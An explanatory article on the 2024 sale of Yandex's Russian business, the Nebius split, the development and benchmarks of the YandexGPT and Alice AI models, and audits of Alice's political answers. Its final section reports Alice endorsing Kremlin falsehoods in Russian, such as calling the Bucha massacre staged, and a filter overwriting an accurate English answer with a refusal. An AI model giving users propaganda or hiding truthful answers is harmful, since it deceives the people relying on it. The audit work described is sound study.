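# Yandex, YandexGPT and Nebius: the 2024 break-up of Russia's largest internet company

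## Yandex before the war and the sale of its Russian business

Yandex is Russia's largest internet company. It launched its search engine in 1997 and expanded into advertising, taxis, food delivery, online shopping and banking. Managers in Moscow ran the company, but from 2007 its parent was a Dutch holding company, Yandex N.V., which listed on Nasdaq in 2011 and on the Moscow Exchange in 2014. In November 2021 the group's market value was about $30 billion.

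That business included Alice, an AI assistant that people talk or type to in Yandex's apps, browser and smart speakers. In May 2023 Yandex added YandexGPT, its family of large language models, to Alice. A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and answer questions. Developers train and run the big ones on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations at once.

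The Russian government was increasingly uneasy about foreign influence over companies that hold personal data on Russian users. In 2019 the shareholders of Yandex N.V. agreed to an arrangement meant to settle the matter, described in Yandex N.V.'s *Shareholder Circular* (2024). The company issued a "priority share" to a new Public Interest Foundation, which could then block a sale of the group's main businesses, stop anyone from building up a stake of 10% or more, and name two directors. Those directors sat on a committee that could veto giving foreigners direct access to Russian users' data or disposing of important technology. The arrangement in effect gave the Russian state a veto, although the foundation legally held it.

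Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and four days later Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex N.V.'s shares. Later that year the group sold its news service, and Arkady Volozh, its co-founder and chief executive, resigned after the European Union sanctioned him.

### Two years of looking for a buyer

No Western government put sanctions on Yandex N.V. itself, but banks, law firms and suppliers pulled back from dealing with it, and its auditor resigned over compliance concerns. In July 2022 the board set up a committee to look for a solution. The committee considered moving the parent company to Russia, listing the shares in a country on better terms with Moscow, merging with a Russian partner, handing control to the local managers, and making no change. In November 2022 the company announced that it was working on a restructuring, and its advisers in Russia began looking for someone to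 take a controlling stake.

In March 2023 Nasdaq's staff decided to delist the shares. An appeals panel reversed the decision in June, on conditions that included completing a sale. Meanwhile the Russian state was taking over foreign-owned businesses. In April it seized control of the subsidiaries of two energy companies, Uniper and Fortum, and later those of Danone and Carlsberg, which were already trying to sell them. A law of August 2023 also made it possible to suspend a foreign parent's rights in an important Russian company and give the parent's Russian shareholders direct stakes in that company. In September the board dropped its plan to keep a share of the Russian business and opened talks on selling all of it. The possible buyers included Lukoil, an oil company that had taken part in the earlier round.

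The two sides signed on 4 February 2024 and announced the deal the next day. The price was 475 billion roubles, then about $5.2 billion, in cash and shares. The sale needed approval from Yandex N.V.'s shareholders, the Public Interest Foundation, the Russian central bank, the antitrust service and a government commission. Because the group owned a bank, the sale also needed the Russian president's consent.

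The sale went through in two steps. Yandex N.V. sold about 68% of the Russian company to the buyers' fund, Consortium.First, on 17 May, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex NV Says Completed First Phase of Russian Divestment* (2024). It had already sold 3.7% for cash to Yandex.Technologies, which was to use the shares for staff incentives, as Interfax's *Netherlands-based Yandex N.V. exits capital of Russian Yandex* (2024) reported. The remaining 28% or so followed on 15 July.

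### Paying a company in its own shares

The consortium paid roughly half the price in cash and, unusually, the other half in class A shares of the seller, Yandex N.V.

The consortium collected Yandex N.V. shares from investors in Moscow and passed them to Yandex N.V. as payment. Nearly a million people held Yandex N.V. stock that traded in Russia, and after the sale that stock would be in a Dutch company with no Russian business and no Moscow listing. In May 2024, the consortium offered them either 1,251.8 roubles in cash for each share or a one-for-one swap into shares of the new Russian company (Stolyarov and Rodionov, 2024, *Russian consortium announces terms for $5.2 billion Yandex cash and share deal*).

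This suited both sides. Yandex N.V. wanted its money outside Russia, which the authorities normally resisted, and every share the buyers handed over reduced the amount of cash, paid in Chinese yuan, that had to cross the border. The swap also moved Russian shareholders into the Russian company, leaving mostly Western ones in the Dutch company. Yandex N.V. took in 162.5 million of its own shares, about 45% of those outstanding, leaving 199 million. Marrow reported for Reuters, in *Yandex split finalised as Russian assets sold in $5.4 bln deal*, that about 100 shareholders sued, accusing the consortium's trustee, Solid Management, of discriminating between shareholders in the exchange.

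By July Yandex N.V. valued the deal at about $5.4 billion. It received $2.8 billion in cash, which leaves $2.6 billion for 162.5 million shares, or $16 a share.

That $16 is an average of two different prices. The February terms set the first payment at 230 billion roubles in cash plus up to 67.8 million shares. If the buyers delivered no more shares, they would owe another 135 billion roubles in cash at the second closing. Subtracting both cash sums from the total price leaves 110 billion roubles for the first 67.8 million shares, or about 1,620 roubles each (nearly $18 at the February exchange rate). The buyers could replace the last 135 billion roubles with at most another 108 million shares or so, at about 1,250 roubles each, a little under $14. The consortium was paying holders in Moscow almost exactly that second price, so it seems to have made no profit on those shares.

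The deal credited the buyers with $16 per share, about 15% less than the last Nasdaq price before the halt, which was $18.94. It was 11% more than the $14.44 at which the shares traded in the first minutes after trading resumed on 21 October 2024, according to Marrow, in *AI firm Nebius, split from Russia’s Yandex, plunges 26% on Nasdaq return*. Both comparisons are imperfect because a share in February 2022 was a claim on the whole of Yandex, while by October 2024 Yandex N.V. had become Nebius Group, a young AI company with about $2 billion in the bank, according to Nebius (2024). At $14.44 the 199 million shares were worth $2.9 billion, so investors were valuing everything Nebius owned apart from its cash at less than $1 billion.

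The $2.8 billion is the cash from the whole transaction, and Yandex N.V. had received nearly all of it before the second closing in July. According to the company's *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses* (2024), that closing brought in 94.9 million shares and about $180 million. Some reports wrongly attribute the full $2.8 billion to the July closing. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Parent Company Fully Divests from Russia* (2024), for instance, describes it as the sale of a 28% stake for $2.8 billion, and treats the $5.2 billion as the price of the 68% sold in May.

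### The compulsory discount

Since 2022, owners from countries that Russia classes as "unfriendly", a group that includes every EU member, have needed permission to sell a Russian business. Presidential decrees No. 81 and No. 618 give the decision to a government commission, on which the presidential administration, the economy ministry, the finance ministry and the central bank each have one representative. The representatives must agree unanimously. The commission's guidelines call for an appraiser from a recommended list to value the business, and for a price at least 50% below that valuation. They also provide for a "voluntary" contribution to the state budget, and normally for payment into blocked accounts or in roubles that stay in Russia. Yandex N.V. negotiated a price that fit the discount requirement and counted on an exception to the payment restrictions.

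If the discount was exactly half, the appraised value was 950 billion roubles. This is slightly more than the Moscow market value of the entire group, including its international businesses, which was 918 billion roubles ($10.2 billion) over the three months to January 2024.

The final price of $5.4 billion was 18% of the group's $30 billion market value in November 2021. The discount rule explains only part of the gap. The group's market value had already fallen by about two thirds, to $10.2 billion, before anyone applied the rule, which then took half of what was left. Even the $10.2 billion is a doubtful measure of the group's value, because it comes from an exchange on which investors from "unfriendly" countries could not trade.

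The board said it had obtained the highest price possible in the circumstances. It had an interest in saying so, and no international bank had given it an independent opinion on whether the price was fair. Still, the claim is plausible given what happened to other sellers. Softline, a software company, sold its Russian business to its founder for $1, and Danone and Carlsberg lost control of theirs before they could sell them.

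### What each side kept

Between January and September 2023, over 95% of the group's sales came from the businesses that the consortium later bought.

| | Yandex, sold to the consortium | Yandex N.V., later Nebius Group |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Search, advertising, ride-hailing, delivery, shopping, Alice and the language models | Nebius AI (cloud computing for AI), Toloka (training data), Avride (self-driving cars), TripleTen (technology courses), minority investments |
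| Staff | About 25,000 | About 1,300, many of whom had left Russia since February 2022 |
| Brand | Kept the Yandex name | Had to stop using it by the end of July 2024 |
| Technology | Everything the Russian businesses had created | Temporary licences during 2024, nothing long-term |
| Data centre outside Russia | None from the retained businesses | One in Finland, with 2,800 GPUs at the end of 2023 and room for 15,000 |

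The division of technology mattered most for AI. The Russian business kept the models, and Yandex N.V. warned its shareholders that the businesses it was keeping had always relied on software from the Russian side and would now have to write their own. Some of the expertise in building models did go to Amsterdam with Yandex N.V. Its cloud business had more than 400 specialists, including engineers who had built transformer models (the type of neural network behind today's language models) for services with over 50 million users.

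Yandex N.V. also agreed not to enter any of Yandex's principal businesses anywhere in the world for five years from the first closing, until May 2029. It may develop its own four businesses in any country except Russia and Belarus, as long as they do not grow into competitors of Yandex. Over the same five years, with some exceptions, it may not recruit people who worked for Yandex in the year before the first closing or whom Yandex hires in the three years after it. The terms put to shareholders include no matching promise by Yandex not to recruit Yandex N.V.'s staff.

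### Who bought Yandex, and who owns it now

The managers of the Russian business took the largest stake in Consortium.First, 35%, through the company FMP. Up to 50 of them were to take part, each with an indirect stake in Yandex of no more than 5%. Alexander Chachava, a venture capital investor who owns the games company My.Games, took 25%. A fund belonging to Lukoil took 15%. Pavel Prass, who runs Infinitum, a firm that holds securities for investment funds, also took 15%. Alexander Ryazanov, a former oil and gas executive, took the remaining 10%.

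Yandex N.V. hired an international investigations firm to look into each buyer, and the contract required that none be under American, British or EU sanctions. The buyers also had to promise not to sell for a year after the first closing. Soon after that year ended, on 27 May 2025, it emerged that Vladimir Potanin, a metals billionaire who is under sanctions, had acquired 9.95% of Yandex. A critic of the Kremlin told Marrow and Stolyarov, who reported the purchase in *Metals billionaire Potanin acquires minority stake in 'Russia's Google'*, that it was an example of getting round sanctions. According to Bloomberg's *Russia’s Richest Man Gains Stake in Tech Giant Yandex* (2025), Potanin acquired the stake through Ryazanov's former company, Meridian-Servis, which a Potanin affiliate named Catalytic People had bought.

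The fund then distributed its Yandex shares to its members. In July 2025, according to Yandex (2025), the managers held 16.3% of the company, Chachava 16.03% and Catalytic People 9.89%, while Lukoil's fund had passed its stake to two other funds with less than 5% each. These stakes do not quite match the members' original shares of the fund. The fund owned 64.58% of Yandex at the end of 2024, according to Interfax's *Consortium. First closed-end investment fund participants to own shares in Yandex directly* (2025). The managers' 35% of the fund would have been 22.6% of the company, and Ryazanov's 10% about 6.5%. Part of the fund had probably changed hands before the distribution.

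By November 2026 Chachava's stake had reached 19.69%, according to Коммерсантъ's *Александр Чачава покинул совет директоров «Яндекса»* (2026). The EU sanctioned him on 16 November, and he left Yandex's board the same day. According to CNews' *Из совета директоров «Яндекса» под давлением санкций ЕС вышел ИТ-бизнесмен Чачава* (2026), the EU cited his holding in Yandex, which it considers a substantial source of income for the Russian government, and his company's large stake in the online retailer Ozon. Yandex said the sanctions do not apply to the company or its subsidiaries.

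From the summer of 2025, Alexander Kalin, the former head of a brokerage, held another block, with 6.8% of the votes, through a company he has since sold. Olga Bulantseva and Andrei Mordavchenkov now each own 26% of that company and run it under a shareholders' agreement, according to CNews' *Новый акционер «Яндекса» не продержался и двух лет* (2026).

Nobody owns a majority of Yandex. Its managers run the company, and their position depends less on the size of their stake than on special rights they obtained in the restructuring and kept when the fund broke up. Before the sale, the Russian news site www1.ru (2024) reported that the consortium would nominate six of the ten directors and a managers' fund two more. That leaves two seats, the same number that the Public Interest Foundation used to fill at Yandex N.V. The site also reported that special rights would cover matters including the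 budget, large transactions and changes to the charter.

### The Kremlin's welcome and the other reading

Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov welcomed the agreement when the company announced it. Value the Markets' *Tech company Yandex is selling Russian operations for $5 billion* quotes him as pleased that Russian managers would be the main owners and that the company would keep operating. On this account, the state got continuity because a service that tens of millions of Russians use every day stayed open under the people who already ran it.

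Marrow, reporting on the July closing, instead raised the possibility that the end of foreign ownership could tighten the Kremlin's control over the Russian internet. The Moscow Times noted at the time that the Kremlin had long pressed for Yandex to be fully Russian-owned, which at least suggests that officials expected to gain something from it.

It is hard to say how much the sale changed. The foundation's veto dates from 2019 and Yandex gave up its news service in 2022, both while the parent was Dutch and the shareholders largely foreign, so foreign ownership had not shielded the company from state influence. The veto may also have survived the sale. Shortly before the shareholders' vote, www1.ru (2024) reported that the Public Interest Foundation would receive a "golden share" in the new structure, alongside the managers. The clearer loss was oversight from abroad. Until 2024 the people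 who ran Yandex in Moscow answered to a board in the Netherlands, which answered to investors whom the Russian government could not easily reach.

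## The YandexGPT and Alice AI models

After the sale, the Russian company kept the language models, which it had been building for years. In June 2022 Yandex released YaLM-100B, an open model with 100 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and their count is a rough measure of its size. According to immers.cloud, which rents out GPUs, Yandex trained YaLM for 65 days on 800 of Nvidia's A100 chips, using 1.7 terabytes of text.

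Yandex added the first YandexGPT to Alice in May 2023. The model had a second stage of training that earlier models lacked. Yandex first trained it on books, articles and websites that its search technology had selected from billions of documents, then on hundreds of thousands of well-written answers from crowdsourcing and its own AI trainers. Users had to say "Alice, let's get creative" to reach the model, which did not yet take its earlier replies into account.

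In April 2024, Yandex began running the whole Alice assistant on a language model, YandexGPT 3. Alice could follow a conversation, and it cited its sources when it used information from the internet. Yandex said Alice could now handle 95% of queries, up from 60%, but did not explain what counted as handling one. It also put Alice's audience at 66 million people a month, equal to almost half the population of Russia.

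Yandex released YandexGPT 4 in October 2024, a few months after the change of owner, in a stronger Pro version and a lighter version called Lite. Both could take in about 60 pages of text, four times as much as before, and worked through hard questions in steps. Yandex found errors in 2.1% of cases when the models answered from supplied documents, down from 4%. YandexGPT 5 Pro brought a visible reasoning mode to Alice in April 2025, at first for paying subscribers, according to www1.ru's *«Alice» has become even smarter* (2025). In July, Yandex made its most advanced models free to all users, as www1.ru's *Advanced version of "Chat with Alice"* (2025) reported.

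The small model of that generation, YandexGPT 5 Lite, has 8 billion parameters. Yandex pretrained it in two stages. According to *Digest of models based on YandexGPT 5 Lite*, the first stage used 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a context (the text the model can take into account at once) of up to 8,000 tokens. Web pages made up 60% of the text, code 15% and mathematics 10%.

The second stage used 320 billion tokens, about 2% as many, and raised the context to 32,000 tokens. The text was of higher quality, with web pages falling to 25% and mathematics, code and educational material together rising to 55%. Good long texts are scarce and training on long contexts takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to leave both for a short final stage. Yandex published the pretrained weights and then a version tuned for conversation, which d-economy.ru reported was free to download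 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

### Alice AI LLM and its Chinese starting point

In October 2025 Yandex named its strongest models Alice AI. Yandex's *Alice, what's new?* announced a text model, Alice AI LLM, and two models that work with images. The company also promised agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant table.

Alice AI LLM is a mixture of experts. This kind of model splits much of each layer into many small networks, the "experts", and a router sends each token through only a few of them. The router learns which experts to choose during training. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters for every token, but in a mixture of experts the computation per token depends only on the active parameters, those the token passes through. The model needs enough memory for all its parameters, but it can store far more knowledge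 than an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation.

Yandex built this model from the weights of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Alibaba publishes the weights, so any developer with enough computing power can continue the training. Yandex did so with several trillion tokens, concentrating on Russian. This costs much less than starting with random weights, because the model can already handle languages, mathematics and code. The drawback is that Yandex inherited the size and design Alibaba had chosen, along with whatever the model had learned from data Yandex had not selected.

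Yandex did not mention Qwen in its launch announcement. Its engineers name the model in a later technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), by Lialikova, Taekina, Volotova and colleagues.

A cheaper version for businesses, Alice AI LLM Flash, came out in May 2026. It is meant for work with texts and documents, which make up about 60% of business customers' requests to Yandex's models. The headline of www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026) puts its cost at a fifth of that of Western models, but the article itself compares it with Yandex's own earlier products. List prices fit the article's comparison. LLM Reference's *Alice AI LLM* gives $4.10 per million input tokens for the full model, and the site's overview, *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, gives $0.82, a fifth of that, as the lowest price in the family. In Yandex's own comparison, Flash did better than GPT-5.4 mini, one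 of OpenAI's smaller models, in 56% of business tasks.

### Alice AI Foundation LLM

On 21 September 2026 Yandex published the weights of Alice AI Foundation LLM, a model it had trained from scratch. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and change the model, including for profit. CNews described it as an experimental version that Yandex is using to test the design of a future reasoning model for Alice AI's agents.

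The model has 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. Each expert layer contains 512 experts, and the router picks ten of them for each token. One more expert processes every token. Development took about six months, according to Lialikova and colleagues.

Training had four stages:

| Stage | Tokens | Context |
|---|---|---|
| General pretraining | 17.5 trillion | 8,192 |
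| First context extension | 50 billion | 32,768 |
| Second context extension | 240 billion | 262,144 |
| Reasoning and agents | 280 billion | 131,072 |

General pretraining accounts for 97% of the tokens. Yandex used web pages, code, books and scientific papers. It also had language models rewrite many of the documents to help the model being trained remember facts. In an early experiment with encyclopedia pages, a mixture of the original texts, rewrites and question-and-answer pairs raised the score on a factual test by 6.9 percentage points over repeating the originals.

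The model learned to work with long documents during the two context extensions. Few natural texts are long enough, so Yandex relied heavily on artificial examples, such as questions whose answers are scattered through a whole book. As a side effect, the model came to depend too much on the supplied documents. When the engineers added irrelevant documents to factual questions, scores fell by 30–40%. Training on examples with irrelevant material cut the drop to 10%.

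In the last stage, the model trained on long worked solutions to hard problems and on records of agents using software tools. Yandex halved the context length for this stage to save computation, since most of the useful examples still fit and the longest ones tended to be repetitive. Mixing the same reasoning examples into general pretraining helped much less than saving them for the end.

The engineers also trained four versions on 2 trillion tokens each to measure how much each of their changes helped. The average test score rose from 63.0% to 67.0% with the new data, to 68.6% when they added the new architecture, and to 69.1% when they added new training settings. The new data brought almost two thirds of the gain, although the split might differ if they had made the changes in another order.

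One problem was instability. In a preliminary run, the outputs of the expert layers grew rapidly and the training error suddenly jumped. They fixed this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. If a layer's outputs for a token are x₁ to x_N, the penalty is the square of log(exp(x₁) + … + exp(x_N)), averaged over tokens and layers. That logarithm is close to the largest output, so the penalty mostly limits extreme positive values. It did not reduce test scores.

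A Yandex spokesperson told a Russian newspaper that the company had used no foreign third-party components, according to Sputnik's *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026). This is true of the starting weights, which matter most for calling a model "sovereign", but the design draws heavily on published Chinese research. The model relates each token to earlier ones in its attention layers, three quarters of which use Kimi Delta Attention, a method from the Chinese company Moonshot. This method compresses the preceding text into a memory of fixed size, whereas ordinary attention needs more memory as the text gets longer. The routing method comes from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Qwen also contributed indirectly, because Yandex used Alice AI LLM, which descends from it, to help select legal documents for the training data.

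### Filtering the mathematics

For the reasoning stage, Yandex needed difficult mathematics problems with full solutions. It built a collection of them, named MaRS, by searching its own store of web documents and discarding nearly everything it found.

The engineers began with at least 330 billion documents, of which about 140 billion remained after basic cleaning. A classifier kept the 1% most likely to contain mathematics. A language model extracted about 980 million separate problems from these. Removing incomplete tasks and passages of pure theory left 685 million. Of those, 78 million were at competition level, and 39 million of these required a calculation rather than a proof or a construction. A language model then checked the wording for missing conditions and parsing errors, which left 29 million.

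Most of the problems had no reliable answer, so Yandex had a model solve each one eight times and kept it only if at least half the solutions reached the same answer. This filter and some final cleaning cut the 29 million problems to about 1 million, or one for every 140,000 documents. The solutions to those problems total 27 billion tokens.

Agreement does not guarantee correctness, since a model can make the same mistake five times out of eight. The rule also discards problems that are too hard for the model writing the solutions. But performance fell when the engineers instead rejected solutions that disagreed with the answers printed in the source documents, because many of those answers had been garbled in extraction or belonged to problems with a condition missing. Training only on solutions under 8,000 tokens also made the model substantially worse.

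### How it compares

Lialikova and colleagues compared the model with other base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. These included Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has less than half as many total parameters but the same number of active ones, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active.

| Test | Yandex | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
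| LiveCodeBench, one attempt after a worked example | 50.5% | 50.4% | 38.1% |
| HMMT February 2026, best of 32 attempts | 96.9% | 87.9% | Left out |
| WikiWebFacts | 86.5% | 62.4% | 83.2% |
| HardMultiQA | 67.9% | 47.2% | 65.4% |

In LiveCodeBench, the model must find an algorithm for each programming problem and write it out. Yandex's lead over Qwen on this benchmark is 0.1 points with a worked example, 8.5 points with no example and one attempt, and less than a point with no example and eight attempts.

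HMMT is a mathematics competition for school students, run by Harvard and MIT. The score counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts gets it right, which is far more generous than ordinary use of an assistant. The engineers left DeepSeek out because it scored close to zero on this kind of test, although the same model scored 80.7% on MATH-500, another set of competition problems, when given worked examples.

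Yandex built WikiWebFacts and HardMultiQA itself. WikiWebFacts has short factual questions, such as which city gave the jalapeño its name. Yandex took them from encyclopedia articles that often appear in its search results and from common search queries. For HardMultiQA, editors wrote harder questions on topics that people raise with Alice. Some require giving a complete list or finding the error in a short passage, and one involves ordering four rodents by size.

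These tests are useful because translated English questions miss much of what Russians ask about. But they also suit a company whose training data comes from the same search engine, and Yandex used them to guide its choice of data, though it kept the web pages it had looked up for benchmark questions out of the training corpus. It published both tests so that others can run them. On TriviaQA, an English factual test, however, Yandex's model scored 79.0% and DeepSeek's scored 89.4%.

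The new model, with about a third of the parameters, also beat Alice AI LLM's base version on 16 of the 20 tests Yandex gave both. That is probably the most useful comparison for Yandex, since both models serve the same purpose and the new one is much cheaper to run.

These results do not rank finished assistants. A base model continues text, and developers then train it extensively to follow instructions and use tools, which can erase large differences between models. The reasoning stage raised the model's HMMT score from 24.3% to 96.9%, counting the best of 32 attempts. After the engineers gave the versions from before and after that stage the same brief fine-tuning, their scores on a single attempt differed by 3.8 points. Assistants can also search the web, and in another Yandex experiment a small model with search easily beat a larger one without it on short factual questions.

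The closest comparison with leading assistants is a test of 600 tasks in simulated office software, where a model has to find, create and change records. An early version of Yandex's model, after brief fine-tuning, scored 48.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 77.8%, and GLM-5, an open model from China, scored 80.1%. Some of the tasks were faulty and Yandex's model was unfinished, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, and nothing Yandex has published suggests it is close to the leading developers. Yandex's achievement is a small, cheap model that is unusually strong on Russian subjects.

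Yandex's main Russian rival is Sber, a state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models. Sber has trained models from scratch for longer than Yandex. *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes models pretrained from scratch for Russian, including mixture-of-experts models. They made little impression abroad. Clark (2025) called them "not very good" in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 417*.

Sber's models have since become much larger than Yandex's. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* has 702 billion parameters, with 36 billion active. Its successor, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, has 432 billion, with 28 billion active, and Sber also published the base version and training checkpoints. A Telegram post, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra Publicly Released*, reports that the base version outscored DeepSeek-V4-Flash on average across general, mathematical and programming tests. Yandex's model beat the same DeepSeek model on most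 of Yandex's own tests, but Yandex left GigaChat out of its comparison and the two companies used different sets of tests, so the results do not show which Russian model is better. GigaChat needs about nine times as much computation per token as Yandex's model.

### The chips

In 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia. Yandex already had a large stock. It trained YaLM on 800 A100s that year, and in 2023 it described its supercomputers as the most powerful of their kind in Russia and Eastern Europe. Lialikova and colleagues do not give the type or number of GPUs used to train the 2026 model, but they describe training software that runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so the chips were almost certainly Nvidia's. Sputnik reported that Yandex did not disclose the model's development cost.

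A rough calculation shows that the final training run did not require new hardware. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.2 × 10²³ operations for 3 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Eight hundred A100s running at 30% of their maximum speed would finish in about 50 days, less time than YaLM took. Mixtures of experts often run less efficiently, and Yandex also needed computing power for experiments and for rewriting documents, so it may well have used more or newer chips.

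The engineers were certainly economising on computation. Running their best document classifier over the whole web corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, or over ten days on YaLM's 800 chips. They ran less demanding filters first, which cut the computation by more than a factor of ten and kept about 95% of the useful documents. They also rewrote only about 30% of the factual web pages, citing cost. Developers with plenty of chips make similar savings, so this is weak evidence of a chip shortage.

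## What Alice says about politics and what the Russian state requires

A developer can influence what an assistant says about politics at three points. The first is training, when the model picks up the views common in its texts and human trainers then teach it which answers to give and which questions to decline. The second is a filter, a separate program that checks the question or the finished answer and substitutes a stock reply if it finds a forbidden subject. The third is the choice of web pages, because the answers of an assistant that searches first depend on what the search engine ranks highly.

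Yandex has described Alice's training and use of web sources only in general terms that do not cover politics. In 2024 its head of AI development, Alexander Kraynov, confirmed that Alice is meant to avoid some subjects. His reported remarks do not make clear whether the model or a filter is responsible.

### War censorship and the news service

On 4 March 2022, eight days after the invasion began, Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Courts treat the defence ministry's account as the truth. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for a broadcast about Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian troops had killed hundreds of civilians. Russia maintains that Ukraine staged the killings, so an accurate answer from Alice about Bucha could in principle expose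 Yandex's managers to prosecution.

Yandex had already faced this kind of pressure over its news service. In 2008, after the war in Georgia, officials visited its offices to demand that search results and front-page headlines follow the Kremlin's version of events, according to Res Publica's *Yandex*, which reprints an article by EUvsDisinfo, the EU's project against Russian disinformation.

Yandex News used a program to group reports of the same event and rank the groups, and the top five headlines appeared on Yandex's home page. In June 2016 Russia amended its law on information, No. 149-FZ, to make large news aggregators responsible from 2017 for the truth of what they displayed. Aggregators were exempt if they copied word for word from media registered with the state, which gave Yandex a strong reason to rank only those. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the authorities blocked or closed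 most independent outlets, and the rest had to follow the official account of the war. The top headlines could therefore repeat that account even if the program ranked all its sources by the same rules.

A former head of the service accused Yandex of being "a key element in concealing information" about the war. The EU repeated the charge in March 2022 when it sanctioned Volozh's deputy, Tigran Khudaverdyan. In September Yandex sold the news service and Zen, its blogging platform, to the social media company VK, saying that it was leaving the media business. (Res Publica wrongly has VK buying the Yandex brand as well.)

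Yandex kept the search engine, which supplies Alice with web sources. Res Publica reports that two months into the invasion, a Yandex search for Bucha returned only postcard views of the town. The article also cites a 2022 study in which Yandex was more likely than Google or Bing to show false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine.

### Complaints that Alice is not loyal enough

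In May 2024, days after the consortium took control of Yandex, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, attacked Alice for dodging political questions. According to The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot*, Alice would not give the date of an American law on seizing Russian assets, or the location of a monument to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist. It gave the distance from Kyiv to Belgorod, a Russian city that Ukraine often shells, as 429 kilometres, but gave an evasive answer when Medvedev's side asked again. He said its answers gave grounds to regard Yandex's managers as "foreign agents", a status that brings heavy legal restrictions.

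Valery Fadeyev, head of the presidential Human Rights Council, complained the same month that Alice and VK's assistant would not discuss Bucha or the legal status of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) reported him as saying that ChatGPT at least gave both sides. Another council member, Igor Ashmanov, objected to giving both sides, saying that a child should have one answer.

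Kraynov replied that avoiding the answer was "the best thing we can do for now", because a bad answer would most likely have led to a ban. Yandex had to work within Russian law, and an accurate answer risked prosecution. But a refusal now risked an accusation of disloyalty, so only the official answer avoided both risks.

### What the audits found

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined how 14 models responded to "Tell me about" followed by a political figure's name. The study covered 2,371 people, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. Of 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals. YandexGPT 4 Lite and Sber's GigaChat had very high refusal rates in Russian, and both refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. *Censored AI*, a strongly partisan article from Res Publica, puts YandexGPT's refusal rate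 in Russian at 27% and says it was far lower in foreign languages, but Noels and colleagues found that YandexGPT also had a high rate in Spanish.

The researchers used the wording of the refusals to separate filters from tuning. When the same text came back for many different people, they counted it as a stock reply, which suggests a filter. They assumed the model had written the others. YandexGPT gave both kinds of refusal. It refused one request about Hunter Biden, the son of the former American president, by replying that many websites had information on the topic and linking to Yandex's search engine.

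This method is reasonable but not conclusive, because tuning can also make a model repeat one sentence. Some of the individually worded refusals cited only a lack of information about the person. That might explain the refusals in Spanish, but a Russian model should have the most information about Russian politicians.

Noels and colleagues also looked for answers that left out details, such as an accusation of a crime, that at least 80% of the models mentioned. YandexGPT tended to leave out more than most. This result is weaker because YandexGPT also wrote shorter answers and most of the models used for comparison were Western.

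Ihor Samokhodskyi, the founder of the auditing project Policy Genome, tested Alice itself on the war. For *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (2026), he put seven questions to Alice and five other chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions included who provoked the war, whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre and whether it had secret bioweapons laboratories. Two evaluators scored the 126 answers, 21 from each chatbot.

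In Russian, Alice endorsed the Kremlin's account in six of seven answers and never refused. In English, it refused to answer six of the seven questions. In Ukrainian, it mostly either refused or gave the Kremlin's account (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *Russia's war in Ukraine*). The four Western chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) were right 86–95% of the time and never endorsed the Kremlin's account, though they sometimes presented established facts as matters of opinion.

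When asked in Russian about the Bucha massacre, Alice answered that it was staged. In English, it first wrote that there was no convincing evidence that Ukraine had organised the killings, which is accurate. Seconds later, a refusal replaced that text: "There are topics where I might be wrong. It's better to keep quiet". Samokhodskyi captured this on video.

A refusal alone would show that Yandex restricts the product, but not which part of the system does so. The video shows this for one question in English, where the model wrote an accurate answer and another part of the system removed it. The Russian reply was a false statement, which a filter that only blocks answers cannot explain. The statement could have come from the training texts, the tuning or the web pages Alice consulted.

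Russian-language text probably has some effect by itself. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek used the Kremlin's terms in two of its seven Russian answers, but was accurate in English. But the Western chatbots also learned from Russian text and did not endorse the Kremlin's account in any language, so language alone is unlikely to explain six answers out of seven. Running the published weights of YandexGPT 5 Lite on an independent computer, without Yandex's filter or search engine, and asking the same questions would help narrow down the cause, though neither audit did this.

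Samokhodskyi's sample is also small. He asked each question once per language, so a single answer moves a score by 14 percentage points, and chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. His project page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, gives the aim as "not to prove intent or infer causality", but in an opinion piece, *I tested Russia's AI*, he calls Alice's Russian answers "an information weapon". The video is good evidence of deliberate filtering. The Russian answers show what users are told, but they are weak evidence of intent. Alice is also inconsistent. In a comparison by Russia Matters, it dated the start of the war to 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded.

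YandexGPT refused most often in Russian in one audit, while Alice never refused in Russian in the other. The difference may partly reflect the audits themselves, which tested different products with different questions about a year apart. But Alice also seems to have changed. In May 2024 Fadeyev was complaining that it would not discuss Bucha, and by January 2026 it was repeating the official account to Russian speakers. Its critics had asked for this, but there is no proof that their complaints caused the change.

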